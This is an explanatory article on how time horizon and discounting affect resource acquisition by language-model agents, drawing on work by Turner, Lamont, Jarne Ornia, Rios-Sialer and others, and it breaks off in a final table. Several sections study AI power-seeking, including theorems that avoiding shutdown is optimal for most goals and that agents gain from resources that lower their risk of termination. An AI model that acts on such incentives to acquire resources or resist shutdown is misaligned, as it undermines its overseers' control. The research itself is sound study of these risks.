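# Varying time horizon and discounting in resource-acquisition experiments with language-model agents

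## What time horizon and discounting mean, and why a language-model agent has no setting for them

A resource-acquisition experiment measures whether an AI agent gathers more resources (money, compute, access, tools) than its task needs at that moment. Here, the agent is a language model running in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result before choosing the next. Gathering resources takes time, so it is worthwhile only if enough time remains afterwards to benefit from them. In theory, a resource's value therefore depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Testing this requires changing how far ahead the agent plans and measuring how much it gathers.

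Suppose an agent has 40 steps to convert data files and converts one file per step. It can spend the first 10 steps getting access to a second machine, after which it converts two files per step. It finishes 60 files if it gets the second machine and 40 if it doesn't. If it has only 15 steps, it finishes 10 files with the second machine and 15 without. Only the available time differs between the two cases. For some artificial agents, an experimenter can change how much future results count by editing one number, but a language-model agent has no such number.

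### Rewards, episodes and the discounted sum

The number comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in some state (the files left to convert, the machines it can reach), takes an action and receives a reward, here 1 for each converted file. A complete run is called an episode.

An agent that simply added up its rewards would value a file converted at step 1,000 as highly as one converted at step 1. The usual formulation shrinks later rewards:

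$$V = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A reward ten steps away counts 35% as much as an immediate one if gamma is 0.9, and 90% as much if gamma is 0.99.

Gamma can be converted into a length of time. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and call the discounted total S. After the first reward, the same endless stream begins again one step later, so S = 1 + gamma × S, which gives S = 1/(1 − gamma). The stream is worth 10 when gamma is 0.9, as much as ten undiscounted steps, and 100 when gamma is 0.99. This gives the rule of thumb that an agent with discount factor gamma looks about 1/(1 − gamma) steps ahead. In the file case with no deadline, the detour is a loss when gamma is 0.9 (7 discounted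 files against 10) and a gain when gamma is 0.99 (181 against 100).

Gamma can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, which matters for experiments in which the agent is threatened with termination. The chance that the interaction is still running t steps later is then gamma to the power t. An agent with no impatience that weights each reward by the chance that the run lasts long enough to collect it gets exactly the discounted sum. A termination probability of 10% per step is therefore equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9, and the expected length of the run is ten steps.

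The ten-step horizon at gamma 0.9 is only approximate. About 65% of the total weight falls within those steps, so a large enough reward well beyond them can still determine a choice. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which a reward beyond the horizon did so. The agent knew its environment exactly and chose by simulating many possible futures. At any step it could take a reward of 4, or it could choose another action that gave no reward until it had been taken six times in a row, which earned 1,000. The experimenters raised gamma from 0.1 to 1.0 in increments of 0.1. At 0.4 and below, the agent always took the small reward and collected 792 over 200 steps. At 0.6 and above, it always waited for the large reward and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two,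 probably because the simulation was too imprecise to separate them.

By the rule of thumb, an agent with gamma at 0.6 looks only 2.5 steps ahead, yet this one waited six steps for a reward of 1,000, because the size of the reward matters as much as the horizon. Discounted over six steps, the 1,000 is worth about 47, while an endless stream of fours is worth only 10. With gamma at 0.4, the 1,000 is worth about 4, and the stream is the better choice at nearly 7.

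Using a single gamma also assumes that the agent will keep to its plans. Lamont and colleagues tried hyperbolic discounting as well, which follows a curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens, and which some psychologists fit to human choices. At one setting, the agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take the small reward now and start working towards the large one at the next step, so it never started.

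### Why the number is missing from a language model

Lamont and colleagues could set gamma because their agent's planner took it as an input. Changing gamma makes the same agent choose differently in the same environment. If a reinforcement-learning agent has no explicit planner, the experimenter can still train copies with different values of gamma and compare them.

An experimenter can change a language-model agent's weights and its prompt. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the standard description, in which a policy maps the history of observations, actions and rewards to probabilities for the next action, and a good policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. In a language-model agent, the policy corresponds to the model's internal parameters. The discount factor, gamma, is part of the criterion for judging policies rather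 than part of the policy itself.

Language models come closest to having a time horizon and discount rate in training, though it is easy to read too much into the formulas. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) contrast two kinds of training. In preference-based fine-tuning, the model gives one answer to one prompt and receives a score. The episode has length 1 and the discount factor, gamma, is 1, so discounting has no effect. In what they call agentic reinforcement learning, the model acts over many steps, and the objective is a discounted sum of rewards with gamma strictly between 0 and 1.

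Not all training methods follow the survey's formula. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a discounted objective. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) uses no discount. Each run earns 1 for success or 0 for failure, and training maximises the expected success rate. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training many kinds of agents, also defines the return as the undiscounted sum of rewards.

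When a discount is present, its meaning depends on what counts as a step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) distinguishes training in which each action is a token (a word or fragment of a word) from training in which each action is the model's whole reply in one turn. A gamma of 0.99 applied per turn reduces a reward one turn away by only 1%, but applied per token, it reduces a reward that follows a 500-token reply to less than 1% of its value.

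Training with a discount could plausibly affect a model's behaviour. If the only reward comes at the end, a gamma of 0.99 per turn makes a success on turn 20 worth 0.82 and a success on turn 50 worth 0.61, so the updates favour short runs and may instil a habit of finishing quickly. With gamma at 1, a success counts the same whenever it arrives. But such a habit is one disposition among many in the weights, and nobody can recover gamma from it. Even in the far simpler world of Lamont and colleagues, every value from 0.6 to 1.0 produced the same behaviour, so an observer watching the agent could not have told them apart. A language model has also passed through several kinds of training, beginning with the prediction of ordinary text, where there is no sequence of rewards to discount. The gamma in a training paper therefore describes how someone computed the updates, not a preference of the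 finished model.

A language-model agent has no discount factor that anyone can set at run time. The trained model takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token. Developers expose some settings, such as temperature, but temperature controls how randomly tokens are chosen, not how much future rewards count. An experimenter can write "your discount factor is 0.9" in the prompt, but a capable model may do the calculations correctly and still choose its next action on some other basis.

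Researchers can intervene more crudely when a model's weights are open. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the internal activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and raised the relative odds of a long-term over a short-term completion by a factor of about 3.4. Larger coefficients on the vector degraded the text. The coefficient is adjustable, but it has no known conversion into gamma, and the tests did not involve an agent acting over many turns.

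### Four things called "horizon"

Since experimenters cannot set the discount, they set other things, and the literature calls nearly all of them horizons.

The planning horizon is how far ahead consequences can lie and still affect an agent's present choice. The theory of acquisition is about this horizon, but no one observes it directly. Gamma is only one of its causes. Search depth also matters, because an agent can value what happens at step 50 without considering it when planning. The planner used by Lamont and colleagues searched no more than ten steps ahead, so even with a high gamma its recorded plans sometimes covered one trip to the large reward and left out the next.

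Episode length, usually written T, is the number of steps before the environment ends the run. It limits what planning can achieve, but discounting can be the tighter limit. A reward of 1 per step for T steps has a discounted value of (1 − gamma^T)/(1 − gamma). For 20 steps at a gamma of 0.99, this value is 18.2, close to the undiscounted 20, so the end of the episode is the main limit. For 1,000 steps at a gamma of 0.9, the value is 10, and doubling the episode length would add almost nothing.

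A goal can also have a date at which someone judges the outcome. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use "time horizon" for this future moment at which outcomes count. They distinguish it from temporal preference, which is how much the value an agent places on an outcome depends on when it comes. The date may fall long after the episode ends, as when an agent has 40 steps to choose investments for a pension fund that must meet its goal in decades. The date limits which actions make sense, however patient the agent is. If the money must be there in three years, an option that pays out in ten is useless.

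Models do not reliably respect even that constraint. Rios-Sialer and colleagues wrote 960 investment prompts offering $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline between one and five years away, only the six-month option would pay out in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year option 47–53% of the time. Its choices followed the position of the options on the page, and the size of the reward made practically no difference. Of the 30 models compared, only frontier models reached 95–100% coherence, and some of the smaller frontier models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. The task was a single question with a single deadline, which is much easier than planning a run. For small models at least, experimenters cannot assume that a deadline in the prompt has affected the decision.

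The fourth usage comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and is the most likely to mislead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the task-completion time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an agent completes at a given success rate. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

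That figure grades the difficulty of tasks, not how long GPT-5 worked or how far ahead it looked. METR itself rejects reading it as the time an agent can act autonomously, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Measured horizons have since grown far past GPT-5's two hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

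METR's measure is uneven even as a scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In acquisition experiments, METR's number is useful for checking competence. An agent that cannot complete a long task may pass up a resource because it could not have used it, however far ahead it was looking.

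### Stated, enforced and believed horizons

In the example of the agent with the data files, the stated horizon is the "you have 40 steps" that the experimenter writes in the prompt. The enforced horizon is when the program running the loop actually halts the agent, which may be after 40 steps, after 15, or never. The believed horizon is the endpoint implied by the agent's plans and actions, whatever anyone told it. Using "believed" in this sense requires no view about what goes on inside a model.

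Only the believed horizon can influence a decision at step 1. If the experimenter shortens the enforced horizon from 40 steps to 15 without changing the prompt, an agent on its first run, with no other clue, has no information that could change its early choices. The record may still show fewer acquisitions because it contains fewer steps. If the experimenter changes only the stated horizon, the agent receives the information but may not believe it, for instance because earlier limits in the same session passed without effect or because the set-up looks like a test. METR's runs have limits on tokens and time, as most agent evaluations do for reasons of cost, so an enforced horizon is nearly always present even in experiments that never mention one.

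Even when the stated and enforced horizons agree, the experimenter still has to find out what the agent expects. A manipulation check is a separate measurement that shows whether a change altered what it was meant to alter. Here, the experimenter could ask the agent partway through how many steps remain. A correct answer does not show that the agent plans that far ahead, because an agent can report correctly that 31 steps remain and still plan only the next two.

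Experimenters have four main ways of moving these horizons, and each leaves something different unsettled.

| Manipulation | What the experimenter changes | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The date or clock time at which the result falls due | Whether the agent can tell the time, since it knows only the times that appear in its text |
| Step or token budget | The number of actions, or the amount of text, open to the agent | Whether the agent keeps count, and whether the loop really stops it |
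| Task duration | The length of the assignment, for instance an hour's work or a week's | Whether extra time or extra work drives the change, since longer assignments usually bring both |
| Expected termination | The chance that each round is the last, or news that the agent will soon be ended | Whether the agent believes it, and whether it responds to the lost time or to the ending itself |

Of these, a step budget is closest to T in the formulas, because a step in the prompt can be the same unit as a step in the loop. A stated chance of termination is closest to gamma, provided the agent treats that probability as accurate.

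## What theory predicts about acquisition when time is short

Suppose an agent earns *a* units of reward per step, but can stop earning for *k* steps to acquire a tool that raises its reward to *b* units per step. The tool could be a second machine, a paid account or a faster program. With a = 1, b = 1.5 and k = 5, the agent gives up five units now to earn half a unit more at every later step. How long the run must be for the tool to increase total reward depends on what the agent knows about when the run will end.

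### A known deadline

If T steps remain, the agent earns aT without the tool and b(T − k) with it. Acquiring is better when b(T − k) > aT, which rearranges to

$$T > \frac{bk}{b-a}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even horizon. Here it is 15 steps, because acquiring the tool takes five and recouping the five lost units takes ten. An agent that starts acquiring the tool with 14 steps left loses half a unit overall, and one that starts with 16 left gains half a unit.

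The smaller the improvement, the longer the run must be for the tool to be worth acquiring. The break-even horizon would be 55 steps if the tool raised earnings by only 10%, and 7.5 steps if it tripled them. Doubling k doubles the horizon. A resource that takes no time to acquire has no break-even horizon, so an agent that picks one up just before a deadline has not contradicted the theory. An experiment on horizons therefore needs a resource that takes time to acquire.

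The same comparison applies at every later step, with T now the number of steps left. In a 40-step run, an agent first offered the tool at step 25 has 16 steps left and should accept, but one first offered it at step 27 has 14 left and should refuse. Under a known deadline, acquisition should therefore stop some way before the end. Experimenters can observe this cut-off only if they make offers at different points in the run, because an agent that gains from the tool and can have it from the start gains most by taking it at step 1.

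### A constant chance of ending

Now suppose that the run has no deadline but may end after each step, always with the same probability. The chance of continuing then plays the part of gamma. Without the tool, the agent expects to earn a/(1 − gamma). With it, the agent expects b/(1 − gamma), provided the run survives the k steps of acquisition, which happens with probability gamma to the power k. The 1/(1 − gamma) cancels, and acquiring is better when

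$$\gamma^k > \frac{a}{b}$$

In the example, gamma must exceed the fifth root of 2/3, about 0.922, so the termination probability must be below about 7.8% per step. The same threshold for gamma applies to an agent that faces no risk of termination but discounts an endless future.

*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies this equivalence to industrial plants. If a controller acts once an hour and the plant has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, gamma is about 0.999998. The probability of continuing also sets the threshold for cooperation in repeated games.

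A termination probability of 7.8% gives an expected run of about 12.8 steps, which is shorter than the 15-step deadline at which the agent is also indifferent. Two runs with the same expected length can therefore give opposite incentives:

| Length of run (exact or average) | Earned without the tool | With the tool, known deadline | With the tool, constant chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
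| 13 steps | 13 | 12 | 13.1 |
| 14 steps | 14 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 15 | 15.9 |
| 20 steps | 20 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| 40 steps | 40 | 52.5 | 52.9 |

When the deadline or average run length is 13 or 14 steps, an agent with a deadline should refuse the tool and an agent with a constant risk should acquire it. Five steps into a run with a 14-step deadline, nine steps remain. Five steps into a run with a constant risk and an average length of 14, the expected remainder is still 14, because the risk is the same at every step. The chance of getting that far is 69%, so the expected number of steps after the fifth, calculated from the start, is 69% of 14, or 9.7, compared with nine under the deadline. Constant risk gives the higher number for any values of a and b, as long as acquisition takes more than one step. An experimenter who wants to give two groups the same incentive therefore has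 to match their break-even points rather than their average run lengths.

The outcomes are also skewed, which the averages don't show. At the 7.8% threshold, a third of runs end before the tool has earned anything, and only about 30% last beyond the 15 steps the tool needs to break even. A few long runs offset the losses in the others. An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent at this threshold, but one that goes by the typical run, or dislikes risk, would refuse the tool. A refusal at a termination probability of 6% or 7% could therefore come from caution rather than a short planning horizon. A deadline avoids this ambiguity because the agent knows exactly what it will earn with or without the tool.

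Under a constant, known risk that the run will end, the agent's expected remaining time is the same at every step it reaches. If the tool was worth acquiring at step 1, it is still worth acquiring at step 100, so the agent's willingness to acquire it should not fall during the run. A decline towards the end would suggest that the agent expects an unstated deadline.

Real runs often combine a known deadline with a chance of ending early. If the run has a 5% chance of ending at each step before the deadline, the break-even deadline rises from 15 steps to 23. So an agent that believes the stated deadline but suspects that the experimenter may stop it early should refuse some tools that are worth acquiring under the simple formula.

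### Other discount curves

In all these cases, each future step has a weight equal to the chance that the run is still going at that step, the discount, or the product of the two. Acquiring now beats never acquiring if more than a/b of the total weight falls after the first k steps. In the example, a/b is two-thirds. With a 15-step deadline, the steps are equally weighted and ten of the 15 come after acquisition, which is exactly two-thirds, so the two choices tie.

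The weights need not shrink at a constant rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes the general case, in which the termination rate varies over time and the discount at any moment equals the probability that the run has not ended by then. A deadline at T is the extreme case, where the weight is 1 up to T and 0 afterwards.

An interesting case arises when the risk is constant but the agent doesn't know how large it is. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, build on a 1998 result by the biologist Peter Sozou. If the agent's uncertainty about the termination rate follows an exponential distribution with mean κ (kappa), its chance of surviving to time t is

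$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1+\kappa t}$$

Discounting can follow a hyperbolic curve when an agent doesn't know how likely its run is to end at each step. Runs with a high risk of ending tend to end early, so a run that has lasted a long time probably has a low risk, and the discount rate falls as the delay grows.

Hyperbolic discounting can make preferences reverse. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a choice between $1 million today and $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today, but many would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366. The hyperbolic formula with kappa at 0.2 per day produces both choices, because tomorrow's $1.1 million is worth only about $917,000 today, while a year away the extra day barely reduces the value. An exponential discounter would discount the extra day by the same factor, gamma, in both cases,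 so its preference could not reverse.

With kappa at 0.15 per step, the hyperbolic agent's best plan at step 1 is to keep earning and start acquiring the tool four steps later. If it applies the same discount curve afresh at each step, acquisition is always four steps away and never happens, as with the procrastinating agent of Lamont and colleagues. But if the curve comes from uncertainty about the termination rate and the agent learns from having survived, it acquires the tool on schedule. After four steps without a termination, its estimate of the risk has dropped, and the weights it gives to later steps are a constant multiple of those it gave them at the start. Lamont and colleagues use this condition to define time consistency.

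The predictions depend on what the experimenter tells the agent about how the run might end. An agent with a deadline should lose interest in acquiring resources as the end approaches, while an agent that faces a known, constant risk of being stopped should stay equally interested. If the agent knows that the risk is constant but not how large it is, its interest should grow the longer it survives.

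An agent's interest in acquiring a resource can also grow without uncertainty. Lamont and colleagues tested power discounting, which weights a reward by the agent's age when the reward arrives and makes the agent look further ahead as it gets older. Given a small immediate reward and a large delayed one, the agent took the small reward for about the first 100 of 200 steps, then mixed the two, and by the end collected only the large one. Its plans never conflicted with its later actions. If the weight on step t is 1/t², an agent offered the tool should keep earning at the lower rate until step 23, then acquire it. Late acquisition therefore doesn't always mean that an agent has changed its mind.

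### Power across many goals

The break-even formula requires the experimenter to know what the agent earns and what the tool adds. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, asked what holds when the goal is unknown. They defined the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve many possible goals from there. To calculate it, draw a reward function at random, find the most discounted reward that any agent could collect from the state, and average over many draws:

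$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(V_{\text{avg}}(s,\gamma) - \mathbb{E}[r]\right)$$

Here V_avg is the average of those best totals. Subtracting E[r], the expected reward of a single state, removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent doesn't control. The factor in front converts the total to a per-step value.

An example from Turner and colleagues shows how power depends on gamma. From state A, the agent must spend one step in an intermediate state before settling permanently in any of three end states. From state B, it can settle at once in either of two. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, so the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two 2/3. The power of A is 1/2 + gamma/4, and the power of B is 2/3 whatever gamma is. A has more power only when gamma exceeds 2/3, so moving to A counts as seeking power for a patient agent and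 as giving it up for an impatient one. They also proved that, in general, a forced delay of k steps multiplies the contribution of later power by gamma^k, the same factor as in the rule for the tool.

At gamma = 0, optimal agents care only about the next reward. Turner and colleagues showed that if goals are drawn without favouring any state, no action is then optimal for more goals than another, so optimal agents have no general tendency to seek resources or survival. As gamma approaches 1, only rewards in the states where the agent ends up permanently matter, so actions that keep more of these end states open become optimal for more goals. In their example, a small grid world, the agent can settle in any of 11 states, one of which represents shutdown. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for 10/11 of goals. If the agent must act to prevent shutdown,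 doing so is optimal for the same 10/11, however many steps it takes.

The tool example has the same limitation. At gamma = 1, any tool that raises earnings eventually makes up for the time spent acquiring it, however long that takes. A break-even horizon exists because time spent acquiring the tool reduces earnings, and the theorems for gamma near 1 leave out that loss.

Between the two extremes, the 2019 paper shows that, in the deterministic environments it covers, some action is optimal for more goals than an alternative if and only if changing gamma changes the share of goals for which some course of action is optimal. This requires that the agent can sometimes give up a smaller reward now for a larger one later. If an environment offers no such trade-off, changing the horizon cannot change what is optimal. The proof allows the preference between two courses of action to reverse many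 times as gamma rises, up to a limit set by the number of states, although the tool example has a single threshold.

A later version of the paper, retitled *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, no longer assumes that all states draw their rewards from the same distribution. In it, Turner and colleagues proved that some results hold at every gamma between 0 and 1, provided the options available after one action include an exact copy of those available after the other. Few environments are that symmetrical. In those that are, the extra options come without extra delay, as with a tool that takes no time to acquire, so a short horizon gives no reason to refuse them.

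These theorems support predictions about resource acquisition less strongly than their titles suggest. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents accumulate resources when gamma is near 1, extrapolating from results about keeping end states open. In one of their environments, the action leading to more power (3/4 against 2/3) was optimal for only a third of goals, because a state can have a high average value across goals without being the best choice for most of them. The proofs also apply only to optimal agents in finite environments, and they note that learned policies in realistic tasks are rarely optimal.

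*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, 2022) extended the results to decision-making procedures ranging from optimal to random. The procedures need only be retargetable, meaning that a change of goal or some other parameter can redirect the agent's choices towards different outcomes. This brings the theory closer to language models, since a prompt can easily redirect their choices. But retargetability concerns how choices change with the goal, so it gives no break-even horizon for an agent whose goal stays the same while its time runs short.

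### When resources keep the agent running

Everything so far assumes that the agent's actions don't affect when the run ends. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) includes the caveat that a single gamma may be inaccurate when termination depends on the agent's state or actions. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single gamma with a continuation probability that can vary with state and action.

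Contrary to the earlier rule, a resource that adds nothing to an agent's earnings per step can still be worth acquiring if it lowers the risk of termination. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and faces a 10% chance of termination at each step, so it expects to earn 10 in total. It can instead spend five steps earning nothing while it builds a reserve that halves the risk to 5%. It has a 59% chance of surviving those steps and would then expect to earn 20, so building the reserve raises its expected total to 11.8. If the run also has a fixed deadline, building the reserve is worthwhile only when the deadline is at least 41 steps away.

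*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents that stop when their budget reaches zero or after T steps. Each reward or loss changes the budget, so an agent's earnings also keep it running. The agents maximise expected total reward and have no built-in preference for or against risk.

An agent that loses its whole budget also loses all future rewards, which is a reason for caution. But it can never lose more than it has, so a loss of 100 takes only 10 from an agent with a budget of 10, and this makes gambling more attractive. The case for caution is stronger when more steps remain, because the agent has more future rewards to lose.

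The main example is an assistant whose budget is a user's goodwill. It can ask for more detail, which always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 90% and loses 20 otherwise, an average of 7. A very detailed answer earns 10 with probability 95% and loses 100 otherwise, an average of 4.5. With a budget of 10 and one step left, the assistant can lose only 10, so the averages become 1, 8 and 9. It should then give the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user on average. With the same budget and a long horizon, it should ask for more detail and build up goodwill slowly. The very detailed answer stops being the best choice at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. With a large enough budget, the moderate answer is best, and the budget needed for this falls as the end approaches.

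A shorter horizon therefore need not reduce acquisition in these experiments. An agent that is nearly out of money and time may pursue a large gain because it has little to lose, which would raise the count of attempts to gain resources. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also show that penalties do little to prevent this gamble, since an agent with a budget of 10 loses 10 whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000. A designer can discourage it by raising the reward for an alternative, provided that alternative cannot lead to the same bad outcome.

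The model has a single resource, and the agent knows all the probabilities and calculates perfectly. To see whether language models behave similarly, Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave five of them a gambling problem. A player starts with $1 and has a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the player chooses either a silver coin, which pays $1 for certain, or a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Play stops if the money runs out. Over three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final sum of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with silver, but over ten rounds silver is the better start.

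With ten rounds, all five models chose silver. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when the prompt encouraged long reasoning, and the two non-reasoning models (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0) chose silver. When the prompt told the reasoning models to think as little as possible, they also chose silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, with too few trials for statistics. The models stated only a first move.

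The difference may also come from how the models read the rules. The prompt did not specify whether a player who loses $10 while holding $1 still owes the other $9. OpenAI's o3 assumed that a player's balance could not fall below zero, while GPT-4o counted the full $10 loss. If the player does owe the $9, silver is the right choice over three rounds too, so GPT-4o may have taken the horizon into account.

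## Measuring how patient a model is

In an endless run, the five-step tool from the earlier example is worth acquiring only if the agent's discount factor is above 0.922. Experimenters can't set this factor in a language model, but they can try to infer it from the model's choices, as psychologists do with people. If the estimate held across tasks, they could use it to predict which resources the agent should acquire.

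### From choices to a discount rate

The usual instrument is an intertemporal choice, which pits a smaller reward sooner against a larger one later. Most studies summarise the answers with the hyperbolic formula

$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD}$$

Here A is the amount, D the delay, V what the delayed amount is worth today, and k the discount rate. This k is unrelated to the k steps needed to acquire the tool. Fedus and colleagues derive the same curve from an unknown risk of termination, with kappa in place of k. If D is in days, a reward loses half its value after 1/k days, so a higher k means less patience.

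Suppose the choice is between $50 today and $80 in 60 days. The two are worth the same when 80/(1 + 60k) = 50, which gives k = 0.01, so anyone who takes the $50 has a k above 0.01 and anyone who waits has one below it. For example, the $80 is worth about $45 today at a k of 0.013, which makes the $50 better, and about $70 at a k of 0.0025, which makes waiting better. A single answer gives only a bound on k, so a questionnaire includes many items with different break-even values, and the estimate is the k that fits the most answers.

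The other approach is to fix the delay and vary the later amount to find the indifference point, the amount at which the model's choice flips. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices and read off the indifference point. Dividing $1,000 by that amount gives the weight the model puts on money at that delay.

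Testing a model at several delays shows the shape of its discounting. Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in 12 months, so it gives money a year away half the weight of money now. An exponential discounter halves the weight again with each further year, so it would need $32,000 to wait 60 months, while a hyperbolic discounter would need only $6,000.

The hyperbola fitted the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, closely, while the exponential curve fitted them poorly. In larger models, the hyperbolic fit was better and the exponential fit was worse. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape alone doesn't establish this, because a hyperbola with a high k also falls to almost nothing within weeks. The shape does imply that no single gamma describes these answers, and that the model's stated preferences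 could reverse as a reward comes closer.

The trend also covers only some models, since the main analysis excluded those whose answers gave no consistent curve. Because people discount roughly hyperbolically, a larger model may simply reproduce human answers more closely. It could do that without using such a curve to decide what to do next in a task.

### One model, several discount rates

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices between money now and more money later. The human figures used for comparison come from a 1999 study of heroin patients and a control group.

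| Respondent | k per day | Days until a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 |

The models' discount rates were one-eighth to one-fifth of the controls', and 89–93% of their answers fitted a single discount rate (k). On this evidence, language models are very patient and consistent.

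A second measurement on the same items contradicts this. Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for the indifference point on each item by raising or lowering the later amount, up to a maximum of 20 times the immediate amount. Qwen3-4B's median k was 0.018 and its mean 0.076, which made it less patient than the human controls, although it had appeared about five times as patient as them on the questionnaire. The indifference points also varied wildly from item to item, which wouldn't happen if a single k determined all the answers.

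Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering reduced the number of items on which it had an indifference point from 26 of 27 to 10, because it often took the immediate money whatever the alternative. It preferred $31 today to a guaranteed $620 in a week, which would require a k above 2.7 per day, and had earlier cited inflation as a reason not to wait. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the number from 8 to 12.

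The written reasoning didn't always match the choice. In one run Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin patient, chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days. At $925 it chose to wait, even though it had given almost the same argument for taking the money now. Experimenters run into the same problem when they read an agent's reasoning to learn how far ahead it is planning.

Role-playing also changed the results. When answering directly, both Qwen models had a k about 1.6 times higher in the role of heroin patients than without a role, close to the ratio of about two in the human data. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering as a heroin patient, it chose the later reward on 22 of 27 items, often explaining that waiting would help its recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. These answers seem to reflect training text about addiction treatment more than a discount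 rate.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured this sensitivity in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, using a metric they call "Manipulability of Time Orientation": the change in a model's revealed time preference between a future-oriented prompt and a present-oriented one. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options under future-oriented prompts, but only partly adjusted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for. Models that reasoned correctly about time orientation also favoured the future when the decision-maker was an AI.

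A high score on this measure is ambiguous for research on acquisition. It shows that a prompt can change a model's answers, but a model that has just been asked to take a long view can infer whether it is expected to choose the sooner or the later reward. It could give the expected answer without changing how it plans.

Fitting a discount curve also assumes that a model has stable preferences. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, first tested models on four axioms of rational choice. One of them, transitivity, means that a model that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. Tak and colleagues considered the other models too inconsistent for preference estimates and left them out of the later analyses.

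A model can still choose consistently while ignoring time. In choices between a sure sum and a gamble, Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on came close to picking whichever had the higher expected value, but Tak and colleagues also report that reasoning models have only a limited representation of money losing value over time. A model that ignored the dates and picked the larger amount would choose $80 in 60 days over $50 today, so it would score as patient on a questionnaire. To distinguish patience from inattention, a test needs questions where the larger amount is the wrong choice.

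### A deadline that one option cannot meet

The 960 investment prompts described earlier do this when the deadline is one to five years away, because the larger sum takes ten years to arrive. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-4B, among other models. The original can answer with or without reasoning, while the later Instruct-2507 always answers without it. The earlier results for Qwen3-4B on this test are from Instruct-2507. For four of the models tested, the table gives the percentage of prompts on which each chose the ten-year option.

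| Deadline | Qwen3-4B (original) | Qwen3-4B (Instruct-2507) | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 82 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 years | 92 | 53 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
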